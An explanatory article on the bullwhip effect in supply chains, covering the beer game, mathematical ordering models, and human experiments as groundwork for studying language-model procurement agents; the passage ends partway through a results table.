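# Order swings and shortages when autonomous procurement agents interact across a supply chain

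## How orders move up a supply chain, and what an automated buyer does

A supply chain is the series of firms that make a product, store it and pass it along to the customer. Each firm orders from the one before it, and its orders often vary more than its sales. Researchers call this growth in variability from the shop back to the factory the bullwhip effect. It can leave a factory working overtime in one season and nearly idle in another, while warehouses run empty and then overfill.

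For most of the time people have studied the effect, orders came from human managers or from formulas they had set up. Some companies now use procurement agents, software that chooses and places orders with suppliers without a person approving each one. The newest agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. If every firm in a chain used these agents, would orders swing as they do with people in charge?

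### One purchase, from shop to factory

Suppose a customer buys a case of beer. The shop now has one case fewer, so it orders a replacement from a wholesaler. The wholesaler restocks from a distributor, the distributor restocks from the brewery, and the brewery makes more beer. Each of these stages is called a tier. Orders move upstream, towards the brewery, while beer moves downstream to the customer.

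Both trips take time, and the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods is called the lead time. Goods the shop has ordered but not yet received are its pipeline inventory, which some writers call the supply line. If customers ask for more than the shop holds, the unfilled orders become its backlog, which it has to ship later.

A careful buyer tracks the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus pipeline inventory minus backlog. A shop with 3 cases of beer on the shelf, 16 on order and no backlog has an inventory position of 19. A manager who looks only at the shelf sees 3 cases and may well order more to fix a shortage that the 16 cases on order will fix anyway.

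The study of these swings goes back to Jay Forrester, an MIT professor who founded the field now known as system dynamics. *The Beer Game*, by Martinez-Moyano, Rahn and Spencer, traces his interest to conversations with people at General Electric in 1956 and 1957. The company would run its household appliance factory in Kentucky on three shifts, seven days a week, then lay off half the workers two or three years later. Managers blamed the business cycle. Forrester worked through the factory's decisions by hand in a notebook, one line per week, and found that the instability appeared even when market demand stayed constant. He set out the full argument in his 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics*.

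### The rules of the beer game

Forrester's notebook exercise grew into a classroom simulation that has been called the beer game since 1973. It is now the standard experiment for studying the bullwhip effect, and researchers who test software buyers often use it too.

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each starts with 12 cases in stock, and 4 cases a week are flowing through every stage. The team tries to minimize its total cost. At every stage, a case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case in backlog costs $1.00.

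The instructions that Martinez-Moyano and his co-authors reproduce divide each week into five steps:

1. Receive the beer that has reached the end of the shipping delay, and move the other shipments one space closer.
2. Read the incoming order and ship it, along with any backlog, as far as stock allows. Whatever is left over joins the backlog.
3. Record the inventory or backlog.
4. Move the order slips one space towards the supplier. The factory starts brewing what it requested last week.
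5. Decide how much to order, and write it on a slip.

iSixSigma's *The Beer Distribution Game*, a guide for people who lead the game, points out that only the last step involves a decision. The other steps are bookkeeping, so a buyer, human or software, affects the chain only through the size of its weekly order.

If a retailer places an order in week 1, the wholesaler reads it in week 3 and the beer arrives in week 5. The lead time is therefore at least four weeks, and longer if the supplier has run out. The factory waits three weeks for its own production and can brew any amount.

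Players may not talk to each other. Only the retailer sees customer demand; the others see the orders of the tier directly below them, after a delay. In the usual version, customers ask for 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 cases a week from week 5 onwards. This is the only change in demand, and nobody warns the players about it. In the best-known experiment with the game, *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) told players to expect 50 weeks but stopped after about 36, so that nobody would run down stock in anticipation of the end.

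Many versions differ from this. An early one from 1963 raised demand from 4 to 6, ran for about 20 periods and asked players to hold a steady 20 units. A 1969 version charged $2.00 for backlog. *Computerized Beer Distribution Game Management Flight Simulators* (Li, 2000) compared five computer versions and found that some let the user shorten the delays, remove tiers, replace the step with random or wave-shaped demand, or show every player the whole chain. The language-model experiments in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) ran for 25 weeks. Total costs from different versions can't be compared, and a buyer that does well when it can see the whole chain may do badly when it can't.

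### Measuring the swings

The usual measure of the bullwhip effect is the variance ratio, which is the variance of a tier's orders divided by the variance of the orders it receives. The tier amplifies order variability if the ratio is above 1 and smooths it if the ratio is below 1.

Suppose a wholesaler receives orders for 8, 6, 8, 10 and 8 cases over five weeks and sends the distributor orders for 8, 4, 8, 12 and 8. Both series average 8, but the incoming orders have a variance of 1.6 and the outgoing orders a variance of 6.4, a ratio of 4. The wholesaler has only doubled the size of the swings, but the ratio makes the increase look larger because variance squares the deviations.

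Ratios also multiply along the chain. If each of four tiers has a ratio of 2, the factory's production requests vary 16 times as much as customer demand. When demand is perfectly flat, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. In that case, Long and colleagues count any upstream variation as a bullwhip.

A high variance ratio is one of several problems that discussions of supply chains tend to conflate. Orders can oscillate, rising above demand and then falling below it, perhaps repeatedly. Firms can run out of stock, the chain can cost too much to run, and a failure at one firm can spread to others. These problems often, but not always, occur together.

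An extremely timid buyer can cause shortages without amplifying order swings. Suppose all four tiers of the standard game order exactly what their customer just ordered each week. When demand rises to 8 cases a week, the retailer immediately orders 8, but for four weeks only 4 arrive. Its stock of 12 cases is gone by the end of week 7, and in week 8 it has a backlog. The wholesaler and the distributor then run out in the same way, and their late shipments deepen the shortages below them. From week 16 the backlogs stay constant at 12 cases for the retailer, 8 for the wholesaler and 4 for the distributor. The factory has a shorter delay, so it runs out of stock but has no backlog.

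Orders in this chain never exceed 8 and never oscillate, yet three of the four tiers are permanently short. The shortage would not show up in the team's costs either, which are $24 a week both before the step, with 48 cases in stock, and afterwards, with 24 cases of backlog.

Over the same 36 weeks, the variance of the wholesaler's orders is about 1.4 times that of the retailer's, only because the jump in demand reaches the wholesaler's orders two weeks later. In a short game with a single jump, a variance ratio slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence that anyone overreacted.

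Lateness spreads in this example, but the beer game can't show more serious kinds of contagion. Sterman (2015) notes in *Booms, Busts, and Beer* that the game has no financial limits or capacity constraints, and that each customer has exactly one supplier. A retailer can't go bankrupt and leave the wholesaler unpaid, and two retailers can't compete for the same scarce shipment. Results from the game are therefore useful evidence about swings, shortages and cost, but much weaker evidence about whether automated buying could cause a network of firms to fail.

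### Three kinds of automated buyer

The oldest kind is a fixed formula. Most of the formulas in this literature are variants of the order-up-to rule, which orders whatever brings the inventory position up to a target level:

order = target − inventory position (or zero, if that is negative)

The shop described earlier had an inventory position of 19, so with a target of 28 it would order 9 cases. If the target never changes, the rule is a base-stock policy. Li lists several related rules that one of the computer games offers for its simulated players. One orders only when the inventory position falls below a trigger point, another orders the same quantity every time, and a third recalculates the target from a moving average of recent demand. Recalculating the target is a small change, but it matters a good deal for the bullwhip effect. In all of these a person has chosen the rule and its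 settings, and the software only applies them, as a thermostat does. Given the same inputs, it places the same order, and anyone can work out why.

A trained policy starts without a rule of that sort. Its developers use reinforcement learning. The program repeatedly places orders in a simulated chain, gets a score (usually based on cost), and adjusts its internal numbers so that orders which led to good scores become more likely. The result is a function that takes in the state of the chain and returns an order. People still choose the score, the simulator and the information the program receives. A program scored on its own tier's cost may learn to push costs onto its neighbours. Training also fits the policy to the simulator's demand and delays, which may differ from those in the chain where it is used.

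A language-model buyer can place orders without a formula or practice in a simulator. In the experiments of Long and colleagues, a separate model-driven agent takes each role, reads instructions and information about its position, and replies with a quantity. Nobody has specified how it should weigh the backlog against the beer already on its way, so the model works out an approach as it goes and may use a different one the next week. These models also generate their answers partly at random, so the same shop in the same state can get a different order on a second try. A fixed formula does not vary in this way, and a trained policy need not.

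The three overlap. The same researchers further trained one language model with reinforcement learning, scoring it on the cost of the whole chain. In other runs, they set a hard limit on each agent's spending, so the model proposed an order and a fixed rule cut it to fit.

Outside the game, a buyer has to decide how much to order, which supplier to use, what price to agree to, and whether to pay extra for fast delivery. An order-up-to rule sets only the quantity, but a language model can in principle make all of these decisions. Most of the experimental evidence concerns quantity alone, which is a narrower job than firms may want to hand over.

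### The buyer or the chain?

Sterman describes two kinds of explanation for order swings. Operational explanations assume that buyers act sensibly given their limited information and their incentives, so the swings must come from delays, prices or the way suppliers ration scarce goods. Behavioural explanations include the same delays but add buyers who rely on rules of thumb, misjudge time lags or panic.

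He argues that some amplification is unavoidable. An unexpected rise in demand drains stock during the lead time, and the only way to rebuild it is to order more than one sells for a while. (The timid buyers above never did this, and never caught up.) In his simulation of a single manufacturer, a lasting 20% rise in customer orders pushed production starts to more than 42% above their old level about four weeks later. Production starts then fell to the new rate of demand without oscillating, because the simulated managers took full account of the work already in progress. Oscillation appears when a buyer at least partly ignores earlier orders that are still in the pipeline and keeps ordering to fix a shortage they will cover. Human players of the beer game routinely make this mistake.

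If that is right, even a perfect procurement agent would raise its orders by more than its own demand rose, and an agent whose orders oscillate is making an avoidable error. The claim about amplification holds only if the buyer tries to restore its stock and did not expect the rise in demand. An agent that let stock run down could avoid the surge in orders but would have shortages more often.

Researchers can use the beer game to test the two explanations separately. They can keep the delays, costs and demand fixed and replace people with a formula, or a formula with a language model, so that any change in the orders comes from the buyer. They can also keep the same buyer and shorten the delays, or show every tier what customers are asking for. Records from real firms rarely allow either comparison, because a company that changes how it buys has usually changed other things in the same year.

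## Mathematical models of why sensible ordering rules amplify swings

A buyer that follows a formula doesn't panic or forget what it has on order, so if its orders swing more than demand does, the cause must be the formula or the rest of the supply chain. Mathematical models of such buyers show how much amplification ordinary, careful stock control produces, which gives a baseline for judging people and language models.

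### Four causes

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, started from a buyer that does not amplify at all. It follows a base-stock policy, so each order equals the demand since the last one. This is the cheapest policy if past demand reveals nothing about the future, the supplier never runs short, placing an order costs nothing and the price never changes. Lee and colleagues then dropped these conditions one at a time. Each time, a buyer minimizing its own costs ended up with a way of ordering that amplifies swings:

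- **Demand forecasting.** The buyer treats recent demand as a sign of future demand and moves its target to match. Lee and colleagues call this demand signal processing.
- **Order batching.** Placing an order costs money or effort, so the buyer saves up several periods' demand and orders it all at once.
- **Price changes.** The buyer stocks up when the price is low and then orders little or nothing for a while.
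- **Ration gaming.** Buyers ask for more than they need because they expect the supplier to share out scarce goods in proportion to orders.

Batching can produce very large swings even when every buyer orders sensibly. Suppose 20 shops each sell an average of 10 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and each shop orders once every five days. Customers' total daily demand has a standard deviation of about 13 cases. If four shops order each day, the supplier's daily orders have the same standard deviation. Under the formulas of Lee and colleagues, it rises to about 90 cases if each shop's ordering day is random, and to about 400 if all 20 order on the same day. Orders average 200 cases a day under all three schedules.

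Lee and colleagues describe assembly plants in the 1990s whose planning software ran on a monthly cycle and issued orders at almost the same time, so some manufacturers received more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. A firm that sets all its procurement agents to run on Monday morning could send its suppliers similar bursts of orders.

The standard beer game leaves out three of the four causes, because ordering is free, prices don't change, and no supplier has two customers to choose between. The remaining cause, demand forecasting, is the one theorists have worked out most fully.

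### A target that moves with demand

Right after it orders, an order-up-to buyer has an inventory position equal to its target. By the following week, the position has fallen by whatever its customer ordered. The next order has to replace that amount and cover any change in the target:

order = latest demand + (new target − old target)

With a fixed target, the bracket is zero and orders equal demand. If a retailer instead sets its target at three weeks of the latest demand, and customers have been asking for 4 cases a week, the target is 12 cases. When demand rises to 8, the target rises to 24, and the retailer orders 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 cases.

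The wholesaler follows the same rule, but its incoming order has jumped from 4 to 20, so it orders 20 + 3 × 16 = 68. The distributor orders 68 + 3 × 64 = 260, and the factory starts brewing 1,028 cases. At each tier, the increase over the old level of 4 is four times the increase at the tier below.

The table shows the rest of the chain. For simplicity, each order reaches the next tier in the same week. A delay would make the upstream numbers appear later but would not change them.

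| Week | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 68 | 260 | 1,028 |
| 2 to 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 to 28 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 to 122 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 123 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

In week 2 the retailer's order drops back to 8 cases, so the wholesaler's target falls from 60 to 24. With 52 cases already in stock or on the way, the wholesaler stops ordering for four weeks. The single 4-case change in customer demand also leads the distributor to stop for 27 weeks and the factory for 121.

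The retailer's order was sensible, because demand had doubled and it needed 12 extra cases, once, to raise its stock to match. But the wholesaler could not tell those 12 cases from a lasting rise in sales, and it based its forecast on the total order. Lee and colleagues call this double forecasting.

Every buyer in this chain also counted its pipeline inventory in full, so none made the mistake that Sterman blames for oscillation among human players. The table shows that a boom and a long bust at the factory can occur without this mistake. Diagnosing it, in a person or a language model, requires checking how a tier's orders respond to the goods it already has on the way.

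Three times the latest week's demand is a volatile forecast for the next three weeks, and a better forecast would amplify swings less. But Lee and colleagues proved that even the best possible forecast amplifies swings if a high week makes another high week more likely. For a correlation of 0.5 between one week's demand and the next, their formula gives a variance ratio of 1.75 when goods arrive immediately and about 2.8 with a lead time of three periods. They suggest that some of the bullwhip effect among beer-game players may therefore be rational, since players who don't know the demand pattern have good reason to treat changes in demand as informative. They accept, from their own experience with the game, that players also neglect the pipeline.

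The two explanations lead to different remedies. A more capable procurement agent helps only to the extent that mistakes cause the swings. If sensible buyers amplify swings too, firms also have to change the conditions buyers work under, for instance by shortening lead times.

### How fast the swings grow

Long and colleagues built a model of a whole chain around a calmer version of the same buyer. It forecasts by exponential smoothing, which moves the old forecast part of the way towards the newest order:

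new forecast = b × latest order received + (1 − b) × old forecast

The target is *a* times the forecast. A common choice for *a* is the lead time plus one week, so a lead time of two weeks gives *a* = 3. The smoothing weight *b* is at most 1, and the buyer in the table above has *b* = 1.

Take *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.2, and suppose customers order 10 cases more than usual in one week. The retailer's forecast rises by 2 and its target by 6, so it orders 16 extra cases. As the forecast falls back, the retailer orders 1.2 cases less than usual the next week, then 0.96 less, then 0.77 less, until it has worked off the extra 6.

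If demand varies independently from week to week, the variance gain at one tier is the sum of the squares of these responses, per case of extra demand. The sum comes to

G = 1 + 2ab + 2a²b² / (2 − b)

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.2, G = 2.6. Long and colleagues prove that after *k* tiers the variance of orders is at least G^k times the variance of customer demand. Four tiers give 2.6⁴, or about 46. (The exact figure for these settings is about 50. Each tier passes on a more jagged series than it received, and this rule amplifies jagged series most.)

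The one-tier formula is older than this model. Dejonckheere, Disney and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring and avoiding the bullwhip effect*, derived it from control theory and found that it matched an earlier result from statistics. In their figures, the gain depends heavily on the lead time. With *b* still at 0.2 but *a* = 5, which suits the four-week lead time of the standard beer game, the gain per tier is 4.11. The combined gain over four such tiers would be about 286.

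### Random errors in the buyer

So far the buyers have been perfectly consistent, which language models are not. Long and colleagues therefore add a random error with mean zero and variance s² to each buyer's target every week. This error is decision noise, the variation that remains when demand and the state of the chain are held fixed. They use the order-up-to rule as a simple stand-in that lets them calculate how errors travel, and do not claim that language models follow it.

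Suppose the retailer's target is 5 cases too high this week, so it orders 5 cases too many. Next week the error is gone, and the retailer orders 5 too few to return to its normal position. Each error therefore affects two orders, and the variance of the retailer's orders is 2s² even if customers buy the same amount every week.

The wholesaler can't distinguish these disturbances from real changes in demand. It amplifies them by the usual gain and adds errors of its own. Long and colleagues prove that the variance at tier *k* is at least

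2s² × (1 + G + G² + … + G^(k−1))

With G = 2.6 and four tiers, this is about 56s². If each buyer's target is typically off by one case, the standard deviation of orders is 1.4 cases at the retailer and at least 7.5 at the factory, even if demand never changes.

The next table compares the two kinds of growth over four tiers for *a* = 3. The figures in the first row are exact, and those in the other rows are the lower bounds from the two theorems.

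| Smoothing weight b | Gain per tier, G | Demand variance multiplied by | Variance from decision noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed target) | 1 | 1 | 8s² |
| 0.05 | 1.32 | 3 | 13s² |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 46 | 56s² |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2,401 | 800s² |
| 1 | 25 | 390,625 | 32,552s² |

Slower forecasting almost eliminates the amplification of demand, but noise still builds up because every tier adds some. Long and colleagues conclude that noise could become the main source of order swings in a chain with stable forecasts. Whether it does depends on how large s is for real agents, which can be measured only through repeated runs.

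Errors made near the customer matter most because they pass through more tiers. In the row for *b* = 0.2, the retailer's errors account for about 35s² of the factory's 56s², and the factory's own errors for 2s². If a firm could make only one agent in such a chain more consistent, it should choose the retailer's.

Long and colleagues also prove that the variance at a given tier never falls over time, though in this model it soon levels off. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.2, nearly all the growth happens within about five weeks. If the spread between repeated runs of a real chain keeps widening for much longer, something outside the model must be contributing.

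### How much of this carries over to a real chain

The most obviously false assumption is that buyers can place negative orders, returning goods at no cost. In the worked example, the wholesaler would send back 28 cases in week 2 and the distributor 316. Without this assumption, the model is no longer linear and the formulas no longer hold. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption in their forecasting theorem and argue that it does little harm when lead times are short and demand varies little compared with its average.

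That defence is reasonable for one tier but weakens quickly over several. Suppose average demand is 8 cases with a standard deviation of 1, and again *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.2. The factory's requests then have a standard deviation of about 7 and would call for negative production in roughly one week in eight. In reality, production in those weeks is zero, and the surplus takes longer to clear. The multipliers in the lower rows of the table are therefore better read as a sign that orders will hit zero and stay there than as forecasts of a measured variance ratio.

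The model of Long and colleagues also has customer demand varying independently around a constant average. Last week's sales therefore don't help predict next week's, and the best policy is a fixed target, which causes no amplification. The buyer in the model instead reacts to random variation. This is still reasonable, since a real buyer rarely knows that demand is stable, and one with a fixed target would be unprepared for a lasting rise. But some of the amplification comes from preparing for a change that never happens in the model.

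The buyers' errors are less likely to be independent when all the agents run on the same language model. Correlated errors could make the swings larger or smaller, depending on their timing. For *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.2, an exact calculation gives a variance of about 65s² at the factory if the errors are independent. If all four agents make the same error in the same week, the variance is only about 28s², because the wholesaler is already cutting back when the retailer's inflated order arrives. But if each agent makes the error one week after its customer does, for example because an unusually large order triggers it, the variance is about 200s². Delayed errors seem more likely to me than simultaneous ones when agents see only their own part of the chain.

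Persistent errors matter less. If an agent always holds 10 cases too many, the extra stock costs money, but the agent's orders stay steady because only changes in its target affect them.

The model also leaves out capacity limits. A brewery that can make at most 50 cases a week can't produce 1,028, however many its customers order. The limit would flatten the peak in production, but the tiers below would have to wait for their goods. A single order-up-to buyer doesn't order extra while it waits, because late goods still count as on order, but several buyers competing for the same goods would have a reason to inflate their orders.

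The last assumption is the forecasting method. Standard methods make an order-up-to buyer amplify swings because they raise the forecast whenever demand rises. Dejonckheere and colleagues found amplification with exponential smoothing, moving averages and a rule that shifts the target by the latest change in demand. Their conclusion that such a buyer will amplify swings whatever forecast it uses is too broad. If high weeks tend to precede low ones, with a correlation of −0.5, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a variance ratio of 0.25 when goods arrive immediately. A buyer that recognizes such a pattern orders less after a busy week and smooths the flow.

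### Rules that smooth orders

Control engineers study a system by feeding it waves of different frequencies and measuring how large they are when they come out. Dejonckheere and colleagues tested ordering rules this way. Any record of demand is a sum of waves, some slow, like seasonal changes, and some fast, like day-to-day changes. The order-up-to rule with exponential smoothing enlarges waves of every frequency, so it amplifies the swings in any pattern of demand.

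Their remedy is to correct only part of each shortfall:

order = forecast + (stock shortfall ÷ 4) + (pipeline shortfall ÷ 4)

Dividing by 1 instead of 4 gives the order-up-to rule again. They ran both kinds of rule on 30 real 128-period demand records from a manufacturer of fast-moving consumer goods.

| Rule | Variance ratio, independent demand | Range over 30 real records |
|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to, exponential smoothing | 2.44 | 2.04 to 2.50 |
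| Order-up-to, moving average | 1.76 | 1.61 to 1.95 |
| Order-up-to, latest change in demand | 5.00 | 1.86 to 6.13 |
| Partial correction | 0.42 | 0.22 to 1.48 |

Partial correction smoothed orders on 28 of the 30 records, left their variance almost unchanged on one, and raised it by nearly half on the other. The rule shrinks fast waves but enlarges those that take more than about 12 periods to complete, so it does badly when slow movements dominate.

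This weakness becomes serious in a long chain. In *Some Properties of Decentralized Supply Chains*, Ouyang and Daganzo (2005) applied the partial-correction rule to customer demand made up of a large fast wave and a smaller slow one. Demand had a variance of 2.50. The first tier's orders had a variance of 1.23, so a test on that tier alone would have made the rule look successful, but the variance rose to 2.31 at the second tier and 4.92 at the third. By the third tier, the fast wave had almost vanished, while the slow wave had more than tripled in height.

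Ouyang and Daganzo therefore prefer to measure a rule by the most it can amplify swings under any pattern of demand. If that worst-case ratio is no more than 1 at one tier, a chain of identical tiers will never amplify swings, however long it is. They also found that if buyers want a larger inventory position when demand is permanently higher, some pattern of demand will cause a bullwhip effect. This generalizes Sterman's argument about rebuilding stock. Ouyang and Daganzo (2006) later published conditions of this kind that depend only on how firms manage inventory, not on what customers do.

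### What smoothing costs

The retailer whose customers suddenly want 8 cases a week has an inventory position of 4 after the first week's sales and a target of 24. Under the order-up-to rule, it orders 20 cases, 8 to cover a week's demand and 12 to close the remaining gap. If it closed only a quarter of that remaining gap, it would order 8 + 3 = 11. If every tier did the same, their first orders, starting with the retailer's, would be about 11, 16, 25 and 42 cases instead of 20, 68, 260 and 1,028.

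Smoothing orders also slows recovery. The order-up-to retailer is back at its target as soon as it has ordered, while the cautious one is 9 cases below target after its first order and still 0.9 below after its ninth. If demand rises again in the meantime, the cautious retailer is more likely to run out. Dejonckheere and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their simulations and note that order-up-to rules minimize the combined cost of stock and shortages. Smoothing is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more elsewhere than it adds to that cost, above all in factories that would otherwise have to keep changing their production rate.

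Removing amplification altogether can do more harm by leaving a buyer permanently short of stock. Among the rules that Ouyang and Daganzo compared, one never amplifies swings, whatever the demand. A buyer following it orders half of its own previous order, plus 30% of the latest order it received and 20% of the one before, regardless of its stock. With a lead time of two periods, a permanent rise in demand of 4 cases a week would leave this buyer with 17.6 fewer cases on hand, and it would never try to replace them. A retailer that started with the beer game's 12 cases would end up with a lasting backlog.

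They also found that an order-up-to chain in their example stops amplifying order swings, while keeping its stock, if each buyer commits to its orders two periods ahead. The buyer then has to know two periods early what it will need, which is hardest when demand has just changed.

The beer game does not charge for changing production, so a procurement agent scored only on its own tier's costs in that game would gain nothing from smoothing its orders.

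## Experiments with people in the beer game

The formula-driven buyers in the last section counted every case they had on order, and their orders still swung. Most people who play the beer game count only part of what they have on order, and some ignore it. Experiments since the 1980s have measured how much this undercounting adds to the swings, and whether the swings go away when players know what customers will buy.

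### Sterman's eleven teams

Sterman collected the records of 48 games, with 192 players, over four years. Players did their bookkeeping by hand, so he checked the records against a computer model and dropped every game with more than minor errors. That left 11 teams, or 44 people, among them students at MIT's Sloan School of Management, executives on short courses and senior executives of a computer firm. Each player put $1 into a pot, and the team with the lowest cost won the pot. The games with the largest swings tended to contain the most errors, so the remaining teams were probably slightly better than average.

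Their average cost was $2,028. The table gives averages over the 11 teams.

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of highest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Largest backlog | – | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Largest stock | – | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
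| Cost | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |

Stock usually ran down at the retailer first and then at each tier further up. Players ordered more as their stock fell, and backlogs were largest between weeks 20 and 25. When the beer arrived, stocks rose far above their starting level, peaking between weeks 25 and 30, and orders collapsed. A full swing took about 21 weeks, although customer demand changed only once.

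Sterman compared these costs with a benchmark of $204, which a simple ordering rule achieves with the same local information. This is a little unfair to the players because he found the rule's settings by simulating the same game. The settings leave every tier with no stock and no backlog once customers want 8 cases a week, and the players could not have known to aim for that. The chain described earlier, where each tier just passes on the order it received, is a benchmark that doesn't depend on hindsight. It would cost less than $900 over 36 weeks, so the players spent more than twice as much as they would have by making no attempt to manage their stock.

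After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch customers' orders, which only the retailers had seen. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell to between 0 and 12. They blamed customers for swings the players themselves had caused, and many thought better forecasts would have helped.

### A rule fitted to the players' orders

Sterman proposed that players start from the demand they expect and then adjust for gaps in their stock and pipeline:

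order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × pipeline)

If the result is negative, the order is zero. "Stock" here means stock on hand minus any backlog. He estimated four numbers for each player:

- **θ** is the weight the player gives to the latest incoming order when updating expected demand. It averaged 0.36.
- **The target** is the stock the player wants, plus whatever part of the desired pipeline the player counts. It averaged 17 cases.
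- **α** is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week. It averaged 0.26.
- **β** is the share of the pipeline that the player counts. It averaged 0.34.

A player with β = 1 counts all the beer on order, while a player with β = 0 ignores it until it arrives. The benchmark rule has α = 1, β = 1 and θ = 0, which makes it a base-stock policy.

On average, the rule explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders. Only five of the 44 players took account of more than two-thirds of the goods they had ordered but not yet received.

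Suppose two shops each sell 4 cases a week and want 12 in stock. Goods arrive four weeks after the order, and the supplier never runs out. Each shop's customers buy 12 cases in week 1 and 4 a week after that. Both shops correctly expect to sell 4 a week and try to close the whole gap every week (α = 1). The only difference is that one ignores its pipeline and the other counts it.

| Week | Pipeline ignored: stock | Order | Pipeline counted: stock | Order |
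|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 to 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 15 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 18 | 0 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 24 | 44 | 0 | 12 | 4 |

Both shops are 8 cases short after week 1. The careful shop orders 8 extra cases once and waits. The other shop sees the same shortage four weeks in a row and orders the same 8 cases four times. When they all arrive, it stops ordering for nine weeks. By the time it starts again, it has nothing on the way, so its stock keeps falling and it over-orders again. This cycle repeats every 18 weeks indefinitely, with stock swinging between 0 and 44 cases, even though customers buy exactly 4 cases every week.

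Two of Sterman's factory players show the same contrast. The factory player on the Grizzly team had α = 0.65 and ignored the pipeline (β = 0). When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the factory's orders rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later held 69 cases in inventory. The factory player on the Suds team counted the whole pipeline. The Suds distributor's orders peaked at 50, a much bigger shock, but the factory's orders rose only 85% as much as the distributor's.

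Sterman also ran the game with each player replaced by a rule fitted to that player's decisions. Costs fell by about 5%, because the rules did not make the small, erratic week-to-week changes that people did. This drop is a rough estimate of the cost of decision noise among human players, and it is small compared with the cost of their consistent mistakes.

### Cycles that never settle

The forgetful shop's orders keep swinging because its corrections are large and arrive late. With a four-week delay and β = 0, the swings die out only if α is below about 0.45. Sterman's average player had an α of 0.26, so their orders would settle if deliveries were reliable. But suppliers in the beer game run out of stock, which lengthens the delay and makes lasting swings more likely at the same α.

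Sterman, Mosekilde and Larsen (1988), in *Experimental Evidence of Deterministic Chaos in Human Decision Making Behavior*, simulated the rules they had fitted to players in a production-distribution game. With some rules, orders settled to a steady level, and with others they repeated a fixed cycle. Other rules combined cycles whose lengths have no common multiple, so the pattern never exactly repeated. The remaining rules were chaotic. Their orders never repeated even though the rules contained no randomness, and two runs that began almost identically drifted apart until they looked unrelated.

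*Coping with Complexity* (Mosekilde, Larsen and Sterman, 1991) found regions where the slightest change in the settings of a player's rule can produce a completely different kind of behaviour. *Hyperchaotic Phenomena in Dynamic Decision Making* (Thomsen, Mosekilde and Sterman, 1991) examines hyperchaos, in which small differences grow in more than one independent direction at once. *Complex behaviour in a production–distribution model* (Larsen, Morecroft and Thomsen, 1999) found hyperchaos at realistic settings. *Nonlinear dynamic phenomena in the beer model* (Mosekilde and Laugesen) traces the nonlinearity behind these results to the constraint that quantities such as orders cannot go below zero. The linear formulas of the last section leave that constraint out, so they can't produce chaos.

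The chaotic results come from simulations that run much longer than a human game and assume that players never change their rule. A 36-week game covers less than two full swings, which is far too short to tell whether a human team is behaving chaotically. The simulations show that a fixed rule can produce irregular orders, so such orders don't prove that a buyer is random. They also suggest that a little randomness could grow into large differences between runs of the same chain, which matters for buyers as inconsistent as language models.

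### When players know the demand

Lee and colleagues thought that part of the bullwhip effect in Sterman's game might occur because players did not know the demand pattern. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested this by telling players the demand distribution.

Forty-four business undergraduates at the University of Minnesota played in 11 teams. Weekly customer demand was equally likely to be any whole number of cases from 0 to 8, independent of earlier weeks. The experimenters explained this to the players and left it written on the board. Each player earned $5 plus up to $20, depending on the team's cost. Under these conditions the best policy is to keep a fixed inventory target, so no tier's orders should vary more than the orders it receives.

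Orders still became more variable further up the supply chain. The variance of orders averaged 10.7 at the retailer, 18.6 at the wholesaler, 47.8 at the distributor and 58.0 at the factory, while the variance of customer demand was just under 7. (Croson and Donohue give 5.33, which is the variance of a continuous range from 0 to 8.) Variance rose at 27 of the 33 links between tiers.

All 44 players gave less weight to the cases they had on order than to those in stock. On average, an extra case in stock reduced a player's order by 0.24 cases, while an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. Forecasting may well add to the order swings in the usual game, but it can't be their only cause, because the swings also occur when players have nothing to forecast except one another's behavior.

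### When players don't trust one another

*Order Stability in Supply Chains* (Croson, Donohue and colleagues, 2014) removed even the randomness in customer demand. Customers ordered 4 cases every week. Every screen showed this throughout the game, and the players passed a quiz on it beforehand. Each tier began with no stock, no backlog and 4 cases a week on the way. If everyone had ordered 4 cases every week, the team's cost would have been zero.

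None of the ten teams stayed close to that. Even excluding the two most extreme teams, the highest weekly order at the factory averaged 215 cases, and the median team cost was $9,151.

The players' comments afterwards suggested a second cause. Several had worked out that 4 was the right order but doubted that their teammates had. One factory player complained that teammates' orders would "jump from 6 to 200 and back to 4". Croson and colleagues call this coordination risk, the risk of not knowing what rules one's partners follow. A player who fears erratic partners wants a buffer, but because every tier starts with no inventory, the player can build one only by ordering more than 4. That pushes the supplier into a backlog, which seems to confirm that the chain is unreliable.

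Three further experiments tried to reduce this risk or its effects. The table excludes extreme outliers.

| Experiment | Median standard deviation of orders | Median α | Median β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, known demand | 15.7 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
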